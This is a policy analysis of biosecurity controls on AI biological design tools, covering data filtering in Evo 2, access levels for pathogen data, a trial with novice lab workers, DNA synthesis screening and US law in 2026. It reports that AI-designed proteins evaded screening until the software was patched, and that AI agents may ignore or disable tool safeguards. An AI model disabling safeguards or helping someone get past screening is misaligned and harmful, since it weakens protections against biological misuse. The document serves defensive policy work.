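In a hypothetical case, a rich AI company, a smaller firm and a hobbyist each have a fixed annual budget, and at first none of them can train a model with some dangerous ability. The company becomes able to do so first, and the smaller firm follows a few years later. By the time the hobbyist can afford it, the company has moved on to a better model. Real companies have also increased their spending quickly, which lengthens their lead.

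According to this account, a rule that binds only the leading developers gives governments time, which they should use to prepare defences. The leaders' advantage also shrinks once a technology approaches a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader has little room to do better than others. If some task in protein design is close to a ceiling, small groups will catch up with the leaders on that task, however much the leaders spend.

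Suppose a model costs $10 million to train, and the cost of matching it falls to a third of its previous level each year. After four years, matching it would cost $10 million divided by 3⁴, or about $123,000. A well-funded university group could then afford what was once a project for a large company.

The threefold rate is an assumption, but it is close to some rates reported for other kinds of AI. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a nearly fourfold drop each year. The company Mosaic claimed in 2022 that it could match the language model GPT-3 for a tenth of what it would have cost two years earlier, a drop of slightly more than threefold each year.

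Nobody seems to have published a yearly rate at which the cost of training a biological model to a given level of performance falls. The best available comparison may come from *ProtModernBERT* (Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues, 2026), which describes a small protein model trained with 5.8 × 10²⁰ operations. It matched or came close to ProtBERT, a 2020 model that took about ten times as many. A tenfold saving over six years is roughly 1.5-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that the cost of matching a given model's performance halves about every year.

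This estimate is shaky. Martínez and colleagues work for a company, Multiverse Computing, and were testing a new design, not measuring annual progress. They also found that a small version of ESM-2, a protein model from 2022, usually performed best, though they estimate it needed only about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. Most of the saving since 2020 may therefore have come in the first two years.

| Years later | Cost if only hardware improves (halves every two years) | Cost if it halves every year | Cost if it falls threefold every year |
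|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1 | $7.1 million | $5 million | $3.3 million |
| 2 | $5 million | $2.5 million | $1.1 million |
| 4 | $2.5 million | $625,000 | $123,000 |
| 6 | $1.25 million | $156,000 | $14,000 |

At the threefold rate, a model that only a large company can afford today would be affordable for a single laboratory in about six years. If only hardware improves, the same model would still cost more than a million dollars at that point.

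Developers can also save money by starting from someone else's model. *HD-Prot* (2025) compares the cost of adding information about protein shapes to two existing protein models of similar size, estimating it at 2,960 yuan (about $400) for the newer model and 31,584 yuan (about $4,500) for the older one. Most of the roughly tenfold difference comes from the lower hourly price of a different chip, though the newer project also used slightly less than half as many processor-hours. The low totals are more informative than the ratio because they suggest that old public models make new ones cheaper to build.

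These rates probably matter less than which tool someone wants to rebuild. *Large Language Models in Bioinformatics* (2025), a survey, reports that the genome model HyenaDNA took about 80 minutes to train on one graphics processor. A student could have paid for that when the model came out, so falling costs matter mainly for the largest models.

Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in expensive general models, but say that some may arise in specialised biological models that need little computing power. In such cases, regulators can't count on large companies to encounter the problem first.

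Their mathematics also assumes that every developer has enough training data, which is often untrue in biology. Data on protein structures and sequences is plentiful, but the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that good datasets are scarce in most other areas, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026). Someone with plenty of computing power might still be unable to rebuild a model trained on measurements that only its developer had.

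### What Evo 2's developers left out

The genome model Evo 2 is the best-known example of developers excluding training data to limit what an open model can do. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained the larger version on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, archaea (another group of single-celled organisms), eukaryotes and bacteriophages. Like the developers of the first Evo, they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, including all those that infect humans. They then published the model's weights, code and training data.

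Brixi and colleagues tested the exclusion in two ways. First, they found that Evo 2 is poor at predicting the next letter in the genomes of the excluded viruses. Second, they compared the model's scores for many variants of a protein with lab measurements of how well each variant works. For bacterial and human proteins, Evo 2's scores agreed with the measurements about as well as those of leading protein models, but for proteins from viruses that infect humans, they found no correlation. According to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*, the model produced only random DNA when users asked it to write sequences for such viruses.

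Nobody trained a version of Evo 2 with the viruses included, so some of the poor performance in these tests might come from viruses being hard to model in general. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by training versions of ESM-2 in five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and comparing models of the same size.

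Leaving viral proteins out of the training data barely affected how well the models handled other proteins. It made them worse at predicting viral sequences, and it made models of the two largest sizes significantly worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations. The loss in performance grew with model size, which is encouraging because larger models might have inferred more of the missing biology.

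On the mutation tests, though, most of the loss came from a single family of viruses. On some other families, the models trained without viral data did about as well as those trained with it. An average drop is therefore weak evidence that a model will do worse on any given virus.

As with the first Evo, further training can undo a data exclusion. In tests by Maiwald and colleagues, it restored nearly all of the lost performance. The data one developer excludes also stays in public databases, where other developers can use it.

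### The bacteriophage genomes

Evo 2's training data did include bacteriophages. The experiment that produced sixteen working phages gives some idea of what genome models can do with a kind of virus their developers haven't excluded.

The phages suppressed their target bacteria and left unrelated strains unharmed. The news site ScienceBlog reports a success rate of about 5.6%, which implies that the scientists tested roughly 285 designs. Even a low success rate is impressive for genomes that had never existed before. Phages that kill chosen bacteria could become useful medicines, especially where antibiotics no longer work.

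Phages are a favourable case, because they have small genomes and scientists can test them quickly and safely in dishes of bacteria. But the experiment makes the developers' decision to leave out human viruses look more sensible, since there would have been little reason to leave out any viruses if genome models could not design a working one.

### Five levels for pathogen data

If developers can only exclude data from their own models, somebody else has to decide who gets the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from it. The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

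| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Accreditation of each user's identity |
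| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses that infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms | Screening in advance, in a secure environment |

In a secure environment, scientists would send their code to the data instead of downloading it. Staff would check the results before releasing them, and no one could remove the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. Health researchers already use similar systems for patient records, such as OpenSAFELY in England. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that these systems have not had to support large AI training runs, which would need expensive computing clusters.

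The restrictions would affect only a small part of biology, an estimated 1% of the data, according to *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on the most dangerous biological data, though they did not necessarily endorse every detail of the five levels. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) brought the argument to a wider scientific audience in *Science*.

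### Why the rules cover only new data

The proposed rules would apply to data that scientists have not yet created. Nobody can recall data once it is on the open web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out, and the same is true of model weights. Restricting a dataset that is already public would inconvenience honest scientists, while anyone with a copy could keep using it. Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to sensitive data, but that "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

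New data is also easier to govern because it is hard to make. Measuring how mutations change a virus takes money, equipment and trained staff, so relatively few laboratories can do it. Even if computing gets cheaper every year, these experiments may not get cheaper at the same rate. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore think data controls may be among the most useful ways to limit dangerous biological models.

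*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes that lead scientists classify their data before collecting it and that committees review their decisions. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. The rules would bind private companies as well as laboratories with government grants. Bloomfield and colleagues also want deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal, because American scientists have sometimes waited months for access to genetic data under existing privacy rules and had no real way to challenge a refusal.

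*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post that otherwise praises the proposal, raises the worry that the restrictions could delay the response to an outbreak. In early 2020, scientists around the world needed data on a new human virus immediately. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, which answers much of this objection. But officials would first have to recognise the outbreak, and vaccine developers would still have to apply for any data they need on related viruses that aren't causing one.

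### Whether public data could substitute

A rule for new data achieves little if a developer can get the same result from data that is already public. Its effect probably differs by level. Public databases already contain a great many viral sequences, so restricting new ones at BDL-1 might not change much. The data at BDL-3 and BDL-4 is mostly about what a virus or one of its proteins does, and much less of it is in circulation, so a rule for new data has the most to protect at those levels.

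This reasoning depends on the assumption that models need functional data to predict dangerous traits. Bloomfield and colleagues make the same assumption because the link between a virus's genome and its behaviour is complicated, but they admit that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. The bacteriophage result also casts doubt on the assumption, because Evo 2 learned from DNA sequences without any laboratory measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the levels will need revision if models can learn enough from large amounts of sequence data.

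Maiwald and colleagues may have come closest to measuring how well other data can substitute for viral data. As they increased the size of their models, those trained on all proteins got better at predicting the effects of viral mutations. Models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), though on non-viral proteins they improved 99% as much. So in this experiment, data from other organisms replaced perhaps a third of what viral data would have added. The experiment covered one family of protein models, and much larger models might do better with the same data.

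Others worry about substitution on a larger scale. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) argues that pooling large collections of genomes from unregulated organisms may also contribute to advanced capabilities. Jaime Yassif of NTI considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogen data will be enough, or whether governments will have to manage access to broader datasets.

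The proposal would be much less appealing if the broader view is right. Scientists may accept restrictions on 1% of biological data, but they would have much stronger grounds to object to restrictions on 20%. A government would then have to choose between a narrow rule that developers could work around and a broad one that damaged ordinary biological research.

Rules in one country would also leave laboratories elsewhere free to publish the same kind of data. Bloomfield and colleagues say that their framework can only work in the long run if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts something similar. They are hopeful because no country benefits from the spread of dangerous capabilities, and because scientists agreed on how to share data from the Human Genome Project. However, that agreement was about making data public. Getting rival governments to restrict data may be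 harder, since each would have to trust the others not to use their own data in secret.

Automation could eventually weaken data controls even if every country adopted them. Teran describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratories. Today's automated laboratories can't handle as wide a range of tasks as a human scientist. But the experts Teran interviewed think that within two to five years, models may design molecules, test them and retrain on the results in a continuous cycle. If a small group could produce its own functional data that way, a government would have to focus more on who can use the laboratories than on who can download the data.

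## Whether skills and DNA screening hold once tools are public

Someone who has downloaded a dangerous design tool still needs skill and synthetic DNA to do harm with it. If nearly all attackers would lack one or the other, governments could tolerate much wider access to these tools. That depends on how quickly AI is reducing the skill required and whether the companies that make DNA would notice a dangerous order.

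### AI agents that run the tools

Design tools have never been easy for outsiders to use. Users have to choose the right tool, prepare the input, type commands, write short programs to connect the tools and judge whether the results make sense. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced general AI, expects AI agents to take over much of this work. These are language models that can plan, use other software and carry out tasks with many steps.

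For example, an agent asked for a protein that blocks a tumour receptor might choose a design model, run it, check the candidates with a structure predictor and discard the ones that look unstable.

The Forum cites a RAND evaluation from June 2026 in which AI agents managed the first steps of choosing and operating several biological tools. Teran reports that OpenAI offers an add-on for its biology model GPT-Rosalind that connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. The Forum thinks agents may soon coordinate several tools across a whole project, from planning the experiments to interpreting the results. Agents could therefore increase the risk without any advance in biology, by letting more people use existing tools.

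The Forum also worries that agents will weaken the safeguards on restricted tools. An agent might reproduce part of a restricted tool's function from published papers and open software, or help a user restore an ability that the developers had filtered out. Recent RAND experiments suggest that safeguards inside the tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them. The Forum therefore also wants controls on the agents and the services they use, such as extra authorisation for risky work, activity logs and human review. A company can impose these controls on an agent that runs on its own servers, but someone who runs an open-weight agent at home can leave them out.

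Most of the Forum's claims are expectations about what agents "may" do, based on conversations with experts. The Forum doesn't measure how much an agent's help reduces the skill a person needs. But agents do seem to be making the tools easier to use, so governments shouldn't rely on them staying difficult to operate.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

Laboratory work may be a stronger barrier than computer work. The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with the kind of work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

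Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Half came from biological fields. After giving everyone four hours of training in how to use language models, they randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These versions of the models lacked the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

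The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no other instruction. They had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks out of five: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that scientists commonly use to deliver gene therapies. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

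| Result | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect ranges from cutting the completion rate to about a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. The difference in the second row narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The difference in the third row meets that standard, but only after excluding people who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

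Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped people somewhat, but it might have helped them a lot or slightly hindered them. They chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one.

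Partial progress also suggests a benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes about the DNA and materials for the assembly task.

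The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists in one summer, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%.

### Newer models, trained users and design tools

Nobody seems to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models, which do considerably better on biology tests. Teran reports how Anthropic and OpenAI assessed their April 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Both companies thought their model could meaningfully help users with some technical background, but could not match an expert's help with creating new catastrophic weapons.

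Beginners gain much more from AI when the work is entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on a set of biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, so the increase in accuracy was closer to threefold. Beginners with and without access scored about the same on only one test, which required long answers about virology.

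These results are consistent if AI is better at explaining and calculating than at teaching someone to work with their hands. Laboratory skill would then be the more durable barrier, and scores on computer tests would overstate how much more dangerous a beginner has become.

People with some training in biology may be a greater concern than the beginners in the trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology could gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed AI's effect on participants' success at growing cells. But 84% of the participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience, so the trial could hardly have shown how AI affects trained scientists.

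The trial also tested language models, not design tools, and participants worked towards known results rather than new designs. In one respect this makes the findings more reassuring, because a new design takes even more laboratory work. Most designs fail, as most of the AI-designed bacteriophages did, so finding one that works means making and testing many. A person who struggles to produce a standard laboratory virus is unlikely to manage that.

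But a person who lacks the skills may be able to pay for them. Contract research companies run experiments for clients, and automated laboratories accept some work over the internet. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, is starting a programme to secure these services (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If such a company doesn't ask what its clients are doing, a client's lack of skill may no longer prevent misuse.

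Lack of laboratory skill probably still stops most beginners, but it doesn't stop trained virologists, and this barrier could weaken within a few years. Governments therefore need a barrier that also works against skilled attackers, and the main candidate is screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### How companies check an order

In 2002 scientists showed they could build poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Private organisations responded by looking for ways to prevent misuse, and in the mid-2000s they developed screening software for companies to use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

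DNA screening has two parts. In the sequence check, software compares the order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins and flags any close match for further review. In the customer check, the company verifies the buyer's identity and checks that they have a legitimate use for the material.

Neither the sequence check nor the customer check works well alone. An order for part of a dangerous virus could come from a vaccine laboratory that needs it for ordinary research, or from a newly registered firm with no laboratory and no scientists. The sequence is the same in both cases, so only the customer check can distinguish them. Without the sequence check, a company would have to investigate every buyer of harmless DNA as thoroughly as a buyer of virus genes.

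The customer check is a less reliable backup for the software than it might seem, because companies usually ask the hardest questions only after the software has flagged something. If the software misses a dangerous sequence, the customer check on that order is likely to be weaker too.

### Tests with AI-designed proteins

Screening software mostly looks for resemblance to known threats, but protein design tools can produce proteins that work like a known one and have a different sequence. To find out whether this would defeat the software, a team led by Microsoft used openly available design tools to generate altered versions of hazardous proteins on a computer (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*). The team generated more than 75,000 of them, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous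 DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. They tested the software with four commercial DNA companies, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on the website of Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

The software could not reliably detect the altered versions. The team and the software's developers then wrote updates that greatly improved detection. In a second trial, the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, the trade publication GlobalSpec reports.

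The 3% of sequences that screening missed is not the share of attacks that would succeed, because the sequences were predictions and it is unclear how many of the proteins would have worked. All of them were variations on proteins already known to be hazardous, so the 97% detection rate is weak evidence of how well screening would catch entirely new ones. Predicting which new proteins would be dangerous is a harder problem, according to an expert reaction published by the Science Media Centre.

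In a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz and colleagues (2026) tested four updated screening tools on shorter pieces of DNA. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (letters of DNA), which exceeded the standard in the American framework. The other two also improved after upgrades. Horvitz and colleagues still think new kinds of screening are urgently needed as design tools advance.

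These two studies are some of the strongest evidence that late measures can work. The design tools were already public and stayed public, but developers fixed a few pieces of screening software. The fix applies to every customer of every company that installs it.

But the developers of screening software will have to keep doing this. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert on several laboratory-related tests, including one on evading screening. Monrad and colleagues strongly support screening, but they accept that it could become less robust than they had hoped and say they would then give it lower priority.

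Screening software could be improved by checking what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, explained that an American standard was due to make this change on 13 October 2026, but that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised to companies. The White House replaced the underlying framework about three weeks later. Biological models are still unreliable at predicting the function of unfamiliar proteins from their sequences, so a legal duty to screen for function may be hard to fulfil.

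### Suppliers outside the system

Better screening software helps only at companies that use it. Monrad and colleagues have set targets for 2030 that more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The table uses invented levels of coverage and detection to show the chance that screening catches a dangerous order sent to a randomly chosen supplier.

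| Share of suppliers that screen | Screening catches 90% of dangerous orders | Screening catches 97% of dangerous orders |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 58% |
| 80% | 72% | 78% |
| 100% | 90% | 97% |

Extending screening from 80% of suppliers to all of them helps far more than raising the detection rate from 90% to 97%. The table's figures are optimistic because they assume that an attacker chooses a supplier at random. An attacker who knows of a supplier that doesn't screen can order from it, whatever the detection rate elsewhere.

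Monrad and colleagues therefore want companies and governments to limit what they disclose, so that outsiders can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. Doing so may make the rules harder to follow. Under the new American policy, the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Scientists need such a list to know which suppliers they may use, but it also lets outsiders work out which companies aren't approved.

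Even if every supplier screened its orders, some routes would remain open. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists have many ways to modify DNA without having it made from scratch (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a *Science* news report). Controls on DNA orders therefore need to be backed by controls on stored pathogens and other materials, which Sentinel Bio's new programme will also cover.

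### Machines that make DNA in the user's laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA. If the machine has no screening, no supplier will notice what the user is making.

*Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that as of December 2024 these machines could make sequences of at most about 120 letters and were not a practical alternative to ordering longer DNA. One leading model cost $292,000. Monrad and colleagues write that laboratory methods have since advanced enough that screening only gene-length orders is no longer sufficient, so these limits are less reassuring than they were.

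Professional forecasters working with IFP expected a machine that can make 5,000 letters of DNA to be available around September 2028. Their middle estimate was that manufacturers would sell only 54 such machines worldwide by 2030, with a likely range of 11 to 172. They expected the cheapest to cost about $190,000.

These forecasts suggest that governments still have time to regulate the most capable machines before they spread. A few dozen expensive machines from a handful of manufacturers are much easier to track than open weights. Manufacturers can also build screening into the machines from the start. IFP describes a system in which a central server checks each sequence and issues a digital certificate, and the machine will not make the sequence without one. Laboratories that keep their machines offline for security can bring the certificate in on a physical device. The screening organisation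 SecureDNA has already put this into practice.

The new American policy similarly requires covered machines to block any job that an approved screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. But Gronvall notes that the rule applies only to new machines. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but does not require it.

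Benchtop DNA synthesisers already in use raise a milder form of the problem raised by design tools people have already downloaded, because machines, unlike files, wear out and need fresh chemicals. IFP recommends standard checks on buyers of those chemicals, which would give governments some influence over old machines too. Yet Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody in the world works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

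### The state of the law in December 2026

The United States had no law that required every DNA supplier to screen, but it had a new condition on federal research money. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which will take full effect in October 2027. The policy will require anyone who receives federal funding for the life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers.

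To be approved, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also verify its customers, report orders that remain suspicious and keep records for at least eight years. Earlier rules relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. NIST will now test both screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them.

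According to NTI, a laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. 王 reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

But privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. Many suppliers serve both federal and private customers, and may find it simpler to screen everyone. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Endy also doubted that NIST would receive enough money for so much work in so little time. A later administration could revise the policy, just as the previous policy was revised.

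Congress could close the gap by passing the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026 with Senator Amy Klobuchar as co-sponsor. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools. Teran reports that some analysts think the bill relies too much on resemblance to known sequences, the weakness that Wittmann and colleagues exposed.

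A similar House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills were still pending in mid-November, when NTI urged their sponsors to merge them and aim for passage early in the next Congress. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

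The bills have unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening, along with leaders of American DNA companies. The DNA companies have a commercial reason to want a law, because those that screen now compete with others that save money by not screening. Restrictions on open models have no comparable support from the people they would bind.

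Other countries were not far ahead. The British government published screening guidance in October 2024 but did not make it compulsory. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty in the European Union. Such proposals become law only if the European Parliament and the member states approve them.

In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks American screening rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell to Americans. This would probably work for large exporters, but not for companies that sell only in their own country or whose customers chose them because they don't question orders, since those companies would have no such incentive.

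### Who can get past the barriers

Screening works best against people who have to buy DNA from strangers and have no convincing reason to want it, which describes most lone attackers and small groups. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes the new American policy will lead companies to screen all their customers, which would make it harder for a skilled person acting alone to obtain dangerous DNA. Against such people, near-universal screening could achieve much of what restricting models would, even if they already had the model.

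DNA screening does least to stop governments. A state weapons programme can employ trained virologists, make its own DNA and tell its suppliers not to screen its orders. Screening is also weak against a trained scientist who works for a respected institution and has a plausible reason for an order. The DNA supplier may flag the sequence, investigate the customer and find nothing wrong.

It is hard to rely on DNA screening alone, because design tools are most likely to help people who are already skilled. A beginner with a powerful design tool still lacks skill and has to get past a suspicious supplier, while an expert in a state programme has neither problem.

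However, controlling the models might not stop a state or a respected scientist either. A state can train its own models. A host that vets users would check the same credentials as a DNA company, so the scientist would probably pass both checks. Managed access would therefore probably add little to screening in this case, where a second barrier would be most useful.

Controls on models add more protection when they keep a dangerous ability out of public tools entirely, because then no one has to check users' credentials. They are also valuable if a model can design a harmful protein unlike anything on a screening list. Screening software might not recognise it, leaving the DNA supplier with only its customer check.

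## Which measures must come early and which can come late

A government can do most about a dangerous design tool before its release, when it usually knows least about the danger. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can confidently predict what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built industries and habits around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

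One of Collingridge's examples was the car. An early twentieth-century British Royal Commission worried about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. The government could have regulated cars easily at that point, but its rules might have targeted dust rather than the problems that later proved more serious.

Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies and policies that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, since he didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem. By that standard, a hosted design tool is a much better choice than one with open weights.

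Collingridge's dilemma fits design tools imperfectly. Cars became hard to control over decades, as people came to depend on them, but a tool with open weights becomes hard to control on the day of its release, perhaps before any scientist depends on it. Officials also sometimes know more at the start than he feared, because they can recognize the danger of a narrow tool early from its purpose, though the dilemma is much harder for foundation models.

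### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner's 2025 essay about AI in general, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, suggests how to use the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it spreads. She calls this time the "adaptation buffer".

Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes policies about the frontier from policies about misuse. Frontier policies concern the best models at any given time, which keep getting more expensive to train. Misuse policies usually concern a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen, and once someone has reached that level, matching it gets cheaper every year.

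A government that tried to keep a fixed capability from spreading forever would therefore have to watch more and more people. Toner imagines nuclear technology improving until a bomb needs only a tiny amount of uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Even real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They were enforceable at all because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

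Toner would rather use the buffer to prepare. Her examples for biology include DNA screening, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring, though she says she isn't a biosecurity expert. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued similarly in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so societies should also reduce the harm that a given amount of spread would cause.

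Toner still sees some value in restrictions because they can lengthen the buffer. She thinks it is useful that companies keep their best models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. The other way to lengthen the buffer is to recognise a dangerous capability sooner, so that preparation starts earlier.

Recognising a capability early matters more for biological design tools. If a university group publishes a tool's weights along with the paper, there is no private period, so any time to prepare has to come from a forecast. Suppose officials foresee a capability two years before anyone builds it. They have three years to prepare if the first developer keeps the tool private for a year, and two if the developer publishes immediately. If nobody foresaw the capability and the developer publishes immediately, they have none. A screening upgrade that takes 18 months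 would be ready in the first two cases but not in the third.

A buffer can also turn out shorter than it looked. Toner warns that a new technique might suddenly and greatly increase the capabilities of models that have already spread. One example may be AI agents that operate old design tools for people who previously couldn't use them.

### Deadlines for nine measures

*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) arranges possible measures by the steps someone would take to create a biological threat with AI. Arranging them by deadline is more useful for restricting tools that have already spread.

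| Measure | Last moment at which it works fully | What it still achieves afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Before the developer publishes the weights | Tells defenders what to prepare for and informs decisions about later tools |
| Withheld weights | Before the first copy leaves the developer's control | Protects new versions and fine-tuned successors |
| Data controls | Before the data goes online | Limit new data of the same kind |
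| Removal from hosting sites | Before anyone downloads the tool | Makes copies harder to find, mainly for casual users |
| Funder and journal rules | Before the project gets its grant, or at the latest before publication | Discourage scientists from using or extending the tool |
| Export controls | Before publication | Cover unpublished weights and physical equipment |
| Criminal penalties for misuse | Before someone decides to attempt an attack | Allow police to stop a plot and courts to punish it |
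| DNA screening | Before an attacker obtains the DNA | Can stop later orders |
| Medical defences | Before an outbreak, with enough time to build them | Reduce the number of deaths |

("Fully" means as well as the measure ever works. DNA screening misses some orders even when it is in place on time.)

A measure that controls information usually has to be in place before the information is published. For this reason, the five Biosecurity Data Levels would apply only to new data. The measures in the last three rows can work just as well after a tool has spread, because they act on what someone does with the tool.

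Criminal law is the clearest case of a measure that can come late. Federal law (18 U.S.C. § 175) already makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. It applies whether the person used a design tool, a textbook or neither, so Congress doesn't need to update it for each new model. However, it does little to deter people who expect to die in the attack or who work for a government.

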